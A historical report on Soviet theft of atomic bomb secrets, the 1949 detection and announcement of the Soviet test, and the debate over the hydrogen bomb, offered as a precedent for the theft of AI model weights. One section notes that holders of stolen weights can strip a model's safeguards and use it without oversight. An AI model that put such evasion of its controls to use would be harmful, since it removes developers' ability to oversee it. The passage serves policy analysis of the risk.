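# The Revelation of Soviet Atomic Espionage, the Nuclear Arms Race, and the Comparison with Stolen AI Model Weights

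## Background on the atomic bomb, its spies and AI model weights

Soviet agents collected American and British secrets about the atomic bomb, mostly during the Second World War, when the Soviet Union was an ally of both countries. Their main target was the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs, and above all its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed them. American officials learned of the most important thefts only years later, and the public learned in stages. In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. In February 1950 British authorities arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on bomb designs, and that summer the FBI arrested Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for atomic espionage. Over the same months the United States enlarged its atomic production, ordered work on a hydrogen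 bomb and tightened its domestic security laws. People now cite the episode as a precedent in arguments about the theft of advanced AI systems, which exist as files that a spy could copy.

### Fission bombs and hydrogen bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of plutonium or uranium-235, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small piece of metal, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. If enough material is packed closely together, each fission causes more than one other, and the reaction grows until the explosion blows the material apart.

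The designer must bring the material into that state very quickly. The plutonium bomb design that the United States tested in July 1945 (the Trinity test) and then used on Nagasaki did this by implosion. Detonators set off high explosives around the core, and the blast compresses the core until it produces a nuclear yield (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*).

The basic idea of the atomic bomb was not secret. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, points out that scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, and any well-read physicist could follow the reasoning from there to a chain reaction. The secrets were in the engineering, and a spy could carry them out of Los Alamos on paper. But a bomb also needs fissile material, either plutonium or enriched uranium, which only a large industry can make. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent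 of natural uranium and behaves almost exactly like the rest, so enrichment plants have to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. To get plutonium, a country must run reactors on tons of uranium and then extract the plutonium chemically from intensely radioactive fuel.

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb nearly four years before it had a bomb of its own. According to PBS's *Race for the Superbomb*, a timeline of the arms race, Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb program, received the details from a spy at Los Alamos on October 18, 1945. The first Soviet production reactor did not reach full criticality until June 1948, plutonium separation began in February 1949, and the first bomb test followed six months later. These dates don't prove that a lack of plutonium was the only cause of the delay, since Soviet scientists were presumably also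 checking the design during those years.

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion needs enormous temperatures, and in the 1940s the only place on Earth where designers could find them was the center of an exploding fission bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) puts the temperature there at more than 100 million degrees. A hydrogen bomb therefore contains a fission bomb as its trigger, and a country without fissile material cannot build one.

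The hydrogen bomb is different in kind because of its scale. Very large fission bombs are awkward to build because too much fissile material in one place sets itself off. Fusion fuel does not do this, so a designer can keep adding more. In November 1952 the United States tested its first true hydrogen device, Mike, and a very large fission bomb two weeks apart. Mike yielded 10 megatons of TNT and the fission bomb about 500 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had yielded about 13 kilotons.

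The Super, a hydrogen bomb design that Los Alamos studied from the war years until 1950, was to use a fission bomb to heat and ignite a large mass of deuterium. A secret conference in the spring of 1946, which Fuchs attended, judged the design workable on the whole. In June 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett finished calculations indicating that it would not work. The Teller–Ulam design, which Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller worked out in early 1951, instead uses the fission bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel. The Mike test proved this design. Older accounts give little detail on the difference between the two. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) explain in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the American program, that classification kept them from describing it accurately and that they had to invent the name "New Super" because the real one was still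 secret.

### The institutions and the secrecy law

The decisions of 1949 and 1950 passed through a few bodies, most of them created by U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). The Act gave the nuclear program to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. The AEC began work in January 1947, and David Lilienthal chaired it through the events of 1949. It owned all fissile material in the country and practically every plant that could make it in quantity. The President had to decide at least once a year how much fissile material to make, so the decision to enlarge the arsenal was his, provided that Congress supplied the money.

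The General Advisory Committee (GAC), a group of nine civilians, gave the AEC scientific advice but had no power to make decisions. Its members gave it much more influence in 1949 than its formal role did. They included the physicists Enrico Fermi and I.I. Rabi, and the chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went to it first. Few other legislators could learn enough to challenge its members.

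Truman created the last body himself. The National Security Council is the forum in which a president's senior officials coordinate foreign and military policy. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, Truman, in *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, named Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal as a special committee of the council. He asked them to judge a coming military request for much more fissile material, which he expected to cost at least $300 million in new plants. When the hydrogen bomb came up that autumn, he put the question to the same three officials.

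Their report led to two documents on January 31, 1950. In a letter to Lilienthal, summarized in NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), the President directed the AEC to assess whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible (the Feasibility order). In the less specific public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. On March 10, he approved a request from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for an all-out effort to develop the weapon (the Crash program).

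The 1946 Act was also a secrecy law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes it as continuing the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in peacetime. It created a category of "restricted data" that covered everything about making or using atomic weapons and about producing fissile material, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. The restriction applied even to documents that nobody had stamped. People who wanted access needed an FBI investigation of their character, associations and loyalty.

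Penalties under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 depended on intent. Passing on restricted data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison, and doing so in order to help one carried up to twenty. Death or life imprisonment required both an intent to injure the United States and a jury's recommendation. The Act could not be applied to the wartime thefts at Los Alamos because Truman signed it after them, in August 1946.

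### The spies

Five of the people below became famous in 1950. The public did not hear of Theodore Hall until the 1990s.

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos and gave Soviet intelligence detailed implosion designs. He went on passing secrets after he returned to Britain in 1946.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944 and volunteered material on implosion.
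- David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, passed on what he learned from working on implosion parts.
- Harry Gold, a chemist, was the courier who collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass.
- Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who never worked for the Manhattan Project, ran a network of industrial spies and recruited Greenglass, his brother-in-law.
- Ethel Rosenberg, Julius's wife and Greenglass's sister, knew of her husband's work and, on OSTI's account, sometimes helped him.

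Carr and McGehee, historians at Los Alamos, judge that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful. They also name another spy, Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who worked on the bomb's firing circuits. Historians confirmed his espionage only in 2019.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, but none of them knew that the others were spying, so the arrests of 1950 depended on a courier, Gold. Fuchs confessed in January, after Venona, the secret American and British decryption of wartime Soviet cables, had pointed to him. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he identified Gold from photographs on May 22. Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, who led them to the Rosenbergs. The FBI learned of Hall separately, in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing under questioning, and the government would not expose Venona in open court to convict him.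 Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* gives the sentences as 14 years for Fuchs and 30 for Gold. Greenglass got 15 years after cooperating, while the Rosenbergs refused to cooperate and were executed.

### The order of events

The table distinguishes four events that happened at different times but are easily confused: the theft, its discovery by officials, its disclosure to the public, and the proof that the rival has the capability. It marks the American responses separately. Most of the dates come from PBS, and the month of Fuchs's arrest comes from the State Department's published records.

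| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 1945 | Beria receives details of the American plutonium bomb | Theft |
| March 13, 1948 | Fuchs gives his Soviet contact in Britain a detailed description of the Super | Theft |
| August 29, 1949 | First Soviet test, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan | Proof of capability |
| September 3, 1949 | An American weather plane picks up radioactivity from the test | Discovery |
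| September 23, 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet explosion | Disclosure |
| October 1949 | The United States approves an expansion of uranium and plutonium production | Response |
| January 27, 1950 | Fuchs confesses in London | Discovery |
| January 31, 1950 | Truman issues the Feasibility order and his public statement | Response |
| February 1950 | British authorities arrest Fuchs | Disclosure |
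| March 10, 1950 | Truman approves the Crash program | Response |
| Summer 1950 | The FBI arrests Greenglass and the Rosenbergs | Disclosure |
| Early 1950s | The FBI learns of Hall's espionage and keeps it secret | Discovery |
| September 24, 1951 | Second Soviet test, of an improved plutonium bomb | Proof of capability |
| November 1, 1952 | The United States tests Mike | Proof of capability (American) |
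| June 19, 1953 | The United States executes the Rosenbergs | Response |
| August 8, 1953 | The Soviet premier, Georgii Malenkov, announces that his country has a hydrogen bomb | Disclosure |
| August 12, 1953 | First Soviet thermonuclear test | Proof of capability |

The public learned of the Soviet bomb more than four months before it learned of Fuchs. The feasibility order came between the two disclosures, four days after Fuchs confessed and before he was arrested, so any claim about its cause depends heavily on what officials already knew about him by then.

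### Model weights, compute and distillation

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there are billions or more. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to improve the outputs. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run the model.

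*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for handling AI as a matter of national security, compares a model's weights to the connections between nerve cells. It notes that anyone who has the weights can use and alter the model without its developers' oversight and remove its safeguards. The worry is greatest for frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time.

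Compute is the specialized chips, and the time on them, needed to train or run a model. Hendrycks and colleagues report that leading AI companies spend the vast majority of their money on compute, and they want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. The comparison fits training a model better than stealing one, because the developer has already done the training, and a thief who copies the weights needs chips only to run the model.

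Distillation imitates a model without stealing anything from its owner's servers. The imitator sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. This takes only an ordinary user's access and compute for training, though the result may fall well short of the original. A government that finds a rival with a suspiciously similar model would have to work out whether the rival had stolen the weights or distilled the model.

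People compare a revealed theft of AI model weights with the events of 1949–1950 because in both cases a rival state cheaply copies something that was expensive to make, and the owner's public finds out. In 1950, the United States responded by building more atomic weapons and starting work on the hydrogen bomb. If news of stolen weights led to a similar response, it could speed up an AI race regardless of what the thief did with the weights.

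## How the first Soviet test was detected and announced

The Soviet Union meant to keep its first bomb test secret. The United States found out within days because the Air Force had recently set up a system for detecting foreign nuclear explosions. Truman had to decide whether to tell the public, and he announced the test two weeks after the CIA first told him that radioactivity had been detected.

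### Building the detection system

A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris, which winds can carry for thousands of miles. A plane can collect some of it on a filter paper mounted outside. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. His directive provided no money and set no priority, according to a history that Doyle Northrup, who had been the program's technical director, and Rock wrote for the CIA's classified journal in 1966.

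Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts that in December 1947 an advisory panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that anyone had, or could develop, the techniques to detect a distant explosion. The Air Force tried anyway in the spring of 1948, during the American tests at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll. Filters mounted on aircraft collected debris well, and Tracerlab, a small private company, analyzed it well. That August the Air Force created an office called AFOAT-1 to run the system, according to Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*.

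AFOAT-1 soon ran short of money. Its first research program called for about $30 million, but a Defense Department committee, also chaired by Oppenheimer, approved only the work on debris and on telling explosions from earthquakes. The committee thought listening for the sound of distant explosions had too little promise. The budget fell to $12 million and then to $6 million. In September 1949, while laboratories were analyzing the Soviet debris, a review panel recommended a budget for the year that was $1.7 million below what the program had already committed. By September 16 the department's research board had ordered AFOAT-1 to stop further spending, and the program had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order. Northrup was not neutral about these critics, but if his account of the budget is right, the United States came fairly close to having no working detection system when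 it needed one.

### From a filter paper to a confirmed bomb

On September 3, 1949, a WB-29 weather plane made a routine flight from Misawa in Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. The crew changed the filter papers at intervals without knowing what they were for. One paper, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts per minute on a Geiger counter. It would not have triggered an alert a month earlier, before the Air Force lowered the threshold from 100 counts to 50. A second paper from the same plane gave 153, above both thresholds. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, according to Burr (2009), who collected the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

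The Air Force sent up additional planes, which by Northrup and Rock's count made 92 special flights between September 3 and 16 and collected more than 500 radioactive samples over an area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The Americans also warned the British that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland, and British planes went up and found it. The next routine British flight was not due until September 14 and might have missed it.

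So far officials knew only that something had released a lot of radioactivity. On September 9 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a memorandum, *Report of Surveilance* (1949). It lists an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, then a volcano, then gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Lynch (2019), in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*, adds that Hillenkoetter allowed for waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant and told Truman there was no confirmation of any man-made explosion.

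The chemists could settle most of this from the fragments left when heavy nuclei split, which are radioactive isotopes that each decay at a known rate. The short-lived isotopes disappear first, so the ratio of one isotope to another shows how long ago the fission happened. Because a bomb makes all its fragments in an instant, different pairs of isotopes should give the same date, whereas the dates disagree for a reactor, which makes its fragments over weeks or months.

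Tracerlab did the main analysis, and Los Alamos checked it on a separate sample. Meteorologists worked out where the contaminated air had come from. AFOAT-1 put the explosion between August 27 and 30, and the Weather Bureau put it between August 27 and 29. Both ranges included the true date. The location was much less certain. Northrup and Rock report only that it lay between the 35th and 170th meridians east, which takes in most of Asia. From the debris, AFOAT-1 also concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium shell. Rainwater that the Navy had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington since April gave further evidence of the test.

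The Air Force then asked Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, to head a panel of outside experts. Oppenheimer was a member, despite his earlier doubts about the method. After questioning the laboratories and the British, the panel reported on September 20 that the evidence fitted an atomic bomb similar in composition to the one the United States tested in July 1945. On September 22 the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, wrote to Secretary of Defense Johnson that he believed "an atomic bomb has been detonated over the Asiatic land mass".

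Some of the best evidence came after the announcement. Chemists separated plutonium from the Alaskan rainwater and found that its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion and ruled out a reactor accident. Analysts also rechecked the sound recordings, which had seemed blank, and found weak signals from two stations. They used these signals to work out that the test had taken place at Semipalatinsk, with a yield of about 20 kilotons. They could not get the location or yield from the debris, and Oppenheimer's committee had thought sound detection unpromising.

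### What American intelligence had forecast

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for forecasting the Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) follows the office's forecasts from 1946 onward. The table combines them with the British forecast, also from Steury, and the joint American estimate of July 1949 that Burr published.

| Forecast | Earliest date | Most probable date |
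|---|---|---|
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA, December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| CIA, July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| American agencies, July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets had only one way of making fissile material | Mid-1953 |
| CIA, August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 (a single date) | January 1951 |

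The earliest date forecast was less than a year after the test, and the most probable date was almost four years after it. Further analysis had made the forecasts worse, since the loose range given in 1946 was closer than the firmer dates that replaced it. The CIA office was also out of touch with the people who detected the test. On September 20, the day the Bush panel reported, it produced a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

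Western analysts' main mistake was to conclude that Soviet factories would run short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known high-grade ore, and the analysts relied on prewar geological surveys that showed little in the Soviet Union. Soviet miners, however, were already working poor but usable deposits in the Urals. Analysts also assumed that the Soviet program would take about as long as the American one had. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) explicitly bases its projections on American, British and Canadian experience. Steury notes that this timetable left out the help the Soviets got from published American information, German scientists and espionage, and from knowing that a bomb could be made.

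The CIA had good evidence against the uranium estimate. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use outside a nuclear program, where it served to separate uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal. An American report of June 1947 acknowledged that the shipments implied two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea on the grounds that the Soviets could not have had the ore.

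Steury offers several reasons why the analysts trusted the geological data. Many were scientists, perhaps more comfortable with survey data than with an agent's report, and one CIA veteran blamed hubris. The office also paid the subject little attention, and none of the about 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Steury rejects the suggestion that the Soviets deceived the analysts.

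Hillenkoetter defended the CIA's record before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on October 17, saying that the estimate had been off by "a few months" and that he did not think the test had taken the agency by surprise. The error was a few months only when measured from the earliest date in the estimate, and the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read out the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The CIA dissolved the forecasting office late in 1950, and critics cited the missed forecast before any other failure.

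Some analysts then overestimated Soviet capabilities. Early in October, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return. Burr points out that they had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

### Whether to tell the public

Two records made at the time describe the argument over announcing the test. George Elsey, a White House aide, interviewed Truman about it, and his notes survive with a draft of the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949). The *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff (Savage)* (1949) records day by day what happened at the State Department.

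According to Elsey's notes, the military wanted to release the news at once. Acheson and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, advised against announcing it yet. Truman's press secretary, Charles Ross, agreed. He told Savage on September 21 that a statement from the President would dramatize the situation too much, and that with strikes threatening, Americans had "about all the bad news they could stand".

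Truman gave Elsey two reasons for waiting. He wanted to be sure there had been an atomic explosion, which was reasonable given how tentative Hillenkoetter's memorandum had been. He also knew that Britain was about to devalue the pound, and he thought two shocks together would be too much. Britain announced the devaluation on September 18, and once the markets had settled he was ready to announce the test.

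The AEC wanted to inform the Joint Committee, as the Atomic Energy Act seemed to require. Truman refused, arguing that this was a matter of military defense. He finally told McMahon on Thursday, September 22, and the Cabinet the next morning.

*National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019) reports that the White House wanted to announce the test before the Soviets could boast about it. A leak was also likely, since scientists at several laboratories and officials of three governments knew by then. Northrup and Rock recount that at a meeting on September 23, officials were considering a delay of a few days for further analysis when Stephen Early, the deputy secretary of defense, took a telephone call. He then told them that a rumor of the test had reached the news wires and the President must announce it immediately.

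This is a little hard to reconcile with Savage's record, in which the State Department heard at nine that morning that Truman would speak at eleven. The rumor may have ended a last-minute argument, but Truman had begun telling Congress the day before.

Announcing the test also revealed to Soviet leaders that the United States could detect their tests. According to Burr, they had not known this and were probably stunned to find out. Neither Savage nor Elsey records anyone raising this drawback. The administration compromised by announcing the explosion without saying how it knew. This did not protect the method for long, because Soviet spies at the British Embassy in Washington reported it. The loss doesn't seem to have been serious, as the United States detected the next Soviet test as well. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the October 1951 announcement of that test reproduces the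 same promise to keep the public informed and the same refusal to give details.

### The statement of September 23

In the five short paragraphs of *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) told the public that the government had evidence of a recent "atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union. He did not give its size or its exact date or location, and he did not call the device a "bomb".

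That was less than the government believed, since Vandenberg had written of an atomic bomb the day before. The vaguer phrase caused confusion, and reporters in New York asked Acheson whether the Soviets definitely had the bomb. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949), he replied that he assumed, for his own purposes, that they had "a weapon which exploded". Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was less guarded. In *Russians Have Bomb*, a press report of September 24, he said that a small atomic explosion was impossible, so whoever had set one off had in effect made a bomb.

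The British and Canadian governments issued their own statements at the same time, which made the news look like a joint finding. *Atomic Energy Soviet Union*, the UK Parliament's record of a House of Commons exchange four days later, shows members pressing Prime Minister Clement Attlee on the wording. A Mr. Blackburn pointed out that many people did not think an "atomic explosion" necessarily meant a bomb. Attlee would not go beyond the announcement, explaining that Britain had to agree with the United States and Canada on what to disclose.

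Most of Truman's statement was meant to reassure. He said that other nations were bound to develop atomic energy and that "this probability has always been taken into account by us". He quoted his own 1945 remark that the essential theory was widely known and that foreign research could catch up. These claims were true, and American leaders had expected a Soviet bomb eventually, but Truman did not mention that their intelligence agencies had not expected one in 1949.

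The same day, Acheson listed four points that he said Truman had made. The last was that the event "makes no change in our policy", but Truman's statement contains no such sentence. In private, Acheson's deputy, James Webb, responded to the news by saying that the United States was now "in a straight race with the Russians", according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday September 23, 1949* (1949), a set of brief notes. Within weeks Truman had approved more production of fissile material.

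### The Soviet reply and the public reaction

The Soviet government answered that weekend through its news agency, Tass, without admitting that there had been a test. *Grave Doubts Held*, a New Zealand Press Association report of September 27, gives the text. Tass said that large construction projects in the Soviet Union needed heavy blasting, which might have attracted attention abroad. It added that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947, when Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov had said that the secret no longer existed. The Russian version read that the country "has this weapon in its possession", but the English version used "had", which suggested that it already owned a bomb in 1947.

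The reply seems odd, because the second nuclear power might have been expected to boast. According to Burr, Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy so as not to give the Americans a reason to speed up their own program. After Truman's announcement, claiming that the bomb was old was perhaps less alarming than admitting it was new. Officials in Washington doubted the claim. Though the government had declined to discuss its detection system only days earlier, they told reporters that American instruments would have detected an earlier test, and that the Soviets could hardly have had a bomb without testing it.

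American officials at first called for calm. McMahon said on the day of the announcement that he saw no need to change the atomic energy law that session. *America to Speed Military Defence*, a dispatch of September 24, quotes General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying that the basic defense plan would not change, but also includes forecasts of faster military preparations. *Atomic War Precautions in U.S.A* reports that by October 10 the Joint Committee had decided to hold public hearings on civil defense and McMahon was calling it "imperative" to hurry.

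Reactions outside the government varied. John Foster Dulles, a leading Republican on foreign policy, warned against both panic and giving in to blackmail. The scientists Harold Urey, Leo Szilard and Samuel Allison told reporters in Chicago that the United States could no longer prevent an attack on Western Europe. They thought it useless to discuss atomic control with the Soviets and proposed a government uniting the North Atlantic nations. Charles de Gaulle told a crowd in Bordeaux that the Atlantic treaty had lost much of its value to Europe now that both sides had the weapon. In Moscow, people gathered around loudspeakers in the squares and seemed delighted, although the newspapers printed the Tass statement as routine news.

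Downs (2015), *1949. Germany Reacts to Soviet Atomic Bomb Revelations*, is the text of a CBS radio broadcast from Berlin on September 26, 1949. Downs found little sign that news of the Soviet test had caused a war scare in Germany. He reported that many Germans already thought war between East and West was inevitable, and that West German newspapers had been more excited about a rail strike. But Berliners worried that the Western powers might leave. A man selling firewood urged Downs to buy the whole truckload, so that the man would know the Americans planned to stay all winter.

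These reports mostly record what politicians, scientists and correspondents said, and none includes a poll, so they are a poor guide to what the average American thought.

The American, British and Canadian governments did not mention spies when they announced the test, and they left open how the Soviets had learned to make a bomb. The 1945 statement that Truman quoted offered an innocent explanation, that foreign scientists had caught up on their own. Burr notes that American analysts did not yet know how far the Soviets had penetrated the Manhattan Project. At the closed hearing on October 17, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets would "stumble on to the very best way" to make a bomb without help from somewhere. Hillenkoetter answered that Soviet science was very good.

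## From the Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb decision of January 1950

When Truman announced the Soviet test, the only American response he had under consideration was a plan to make more fissile material that predated the test. Within days, a few people in Washington and at the weapons laboratories decided that this was inadequate and began to press for the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Truman had apparently never heard of it until October. By the end of January 1950, he had ordered work to determine whether it was feasible.

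### The campaign for the Super

The Joint Committee took up the idea first. On September 29, six days after the announcement, McMahon read its members a paper by the committee's staff director, William Borden, who wanted many more atomic bombs and a concerted effort to build a thermonuclear weapon that a nuclear-powered airplane could carry. The AEC's staff was much less enthusiastic. General James McCormack told the committee that such a weapon might have the force of a million tons of TNT, but that nobody knew how to create the conditions to ignite it, and that it would probably have to be delivered by train or ship. It would also need a lot of tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily than deuterium. Reactors make tritium with spare neutrons, and no American reactor, built or planned, had enough of them.

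The AEC was poorly placed to resist pressure from Congress. Its chairman, Lilienthal, had spent much of the summer answering Senator Bourke Hickenlooper's charge of "incredible mismanagement", based on complaints such as a missing bottle of uranium and a research fellowship for a Communist student. The Joint Committee's majority cleared him, but according to Hewlett and Duncan, the episode left him exhausted and the commission cautious.

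Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, drafted a memorandum to his fellow commissioners on September 30. He argued that the United States had held absolute superiority in atomic weapons until September 23 and now had only relative superiority, which would shrink as the Soviets built more bombs. He believed only a "quantum jump" to a new kind of weapon could restore the old position, and he asked the AEC to consult the GAC about it. The commission spent its October 5 meeting on construction schedules and budgets, so Strauss sent Lilienthal the memorandum afterward. The same day, he had lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers then found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super but wanted Strauss to bring the question to the White House quickly.

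Borden's paper came before Strauss's memorandum, and a group at Berkeley started independently. Strauss nevertheless told Truman later that his memorandum had started the whole debate, and Time's *A Matter of Energy* gives him similar credit, saying that until then nobody in the United States had mustered the "intellectual and moral energy" to decide. On October 6 the chemist Wendell Latimer, one of the Berkeley group, told the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who led the laboratory there, that the Soviets might try to make up for their late start in fission bombs by going straight for a thermonuclear one. Lawrence took the idea to his colleague Luis Alvarez, and the two flew to Los Alamos that evening to see Teller. Teller needed no persuading. He had telephoned Oppenheimer on the day of Truman's announcement to ask what he should do, and he recalled that Oppenheimer told him to keep his shirt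 on.

The visitors from California found little they could speed up at Los Alamos. Ulam's group had worked out how to calculate whether the fusion fuel would burn, but the calculation had to wait for a computer that the mathematician John von Neumann was still building at Princeton. Teller's proposed experiment had to wait for the weapon tests of 1951. Teller suggested that the Californians could help most by persuading the AEC to build a new type of reactor, moderated by heavy water, to produce tritium. They agreed and went to Washington to lobby for the reactor, although nobody knew how to design the bomb that would use the tritium.

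Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez arrived in Washington on October 8 and met with AEC staff and Defense Department officials. On October 10 they had lunch with McMahon, who became more convinced that the hydrogen bomb might save the country. Lilienthal found their enthusiasm distasteful. In New York, Rabi of the GAC seemed glad of their interest, although he would sign a statement against the weapon less than three weeks later. Lawrence then returned to Washington and asked General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic weapons organization, to get the Joint Chiefs to issue a formal requirement for the hydrogen bomb.

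On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the GAC, that the hydrogen bomb's technical prospects were not much better than seven years earlier. He doubted that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target except by ox cart. He worried that Congress and the military had seized on it as *the* answer to the Soviet test, and wrote that the Joint Committee had been looking for "something tangible to chew on" since September 23. But he conceded that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon.

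### What the General Advisory Committee recommended

The GAC met on October 29 and 30, at Lilienthal's request. Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee’s Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, told Lilienthal that none of the eight members present was willing to support a high-priority effort to develop the Super. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

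The members still wanted the United States to expand its work on atomic weapons, with more fissile material, more work on battlefield weapons and new reactors to supply neutrons. They also strongly supported boosters, which are fission bombs with a little fusion fuel added to raise the yield. But the majority insisted that nobody should treat the new reactors as a step toward the Super.

Their technical account began with the plan to use a fission bomb to ignite tritium, which would then ignite the deuterium. They thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They also stressed that theory and laboratory work could not settle whether a particular design would work, and that finding out would require building and detonating it, perhaps many times.

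The GAC doubted that the Super would be a more economical weapon than the fission bomb. The majority estimated that it would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but destroy an area only 20 to 100 times as large. Those figures follow from the way blast spreads. The energy goes out in three dimensions, so the radius of destruction *r* grows roughly as the cube root of the energy *E*, and the area grows as the square of the radius:

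*r* ∝ *E*^(1/3), so area ∝ *E*^(2/3)

A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore reaches about 10 times as far and destroys about 100 times the area, or a tenth as much area per unit of energy. Many smaller bombs with the same total energy, spread over a target, would destroy more. But deuterium was cheap, and the committee concluded that it could not tell whether the Super would do more damage per dollar than fission bombs. It saw no chance that a *small* Super would be an economical alternative to them.

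The Super's size also shaped the moral argument. If the bomb made sense only when it was enormous, it would be useful only against enormous targets, and the members could think of few military targets covering hundreds of square miles. They wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

In the majority annex, six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that a Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that its danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They feared the radioactivity from even a few such bombs and expected that owning the weapon would turn world opinion against the United States. If the Soviets built and used one, they argued, retaliating with the existing stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as retaliating with a Super. They also saw a chance to limit total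 war by example, and so recommended that the United States commit unconditionally never to develop the weapon.

People later disagreed about how much the GAC's advice ruled out. Defenders of the GAC could point to the main report, where all eight members opposed committing to an "all-out effort" at that moment, which leaves room for slower research. But the majority annex says, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer was asked whether this opposed only a crash program. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he answered, "No. It opposed the program." His answer differs considerably from the position in his letter to Conant nine days before the report.

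Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex that condemned the weapon more harshly but took a less absolute position on policy. They called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to tell the world that developing it would be wrong on ethical principles. They also wanted him to invite other nations to pledge not to develop or build such weapons.

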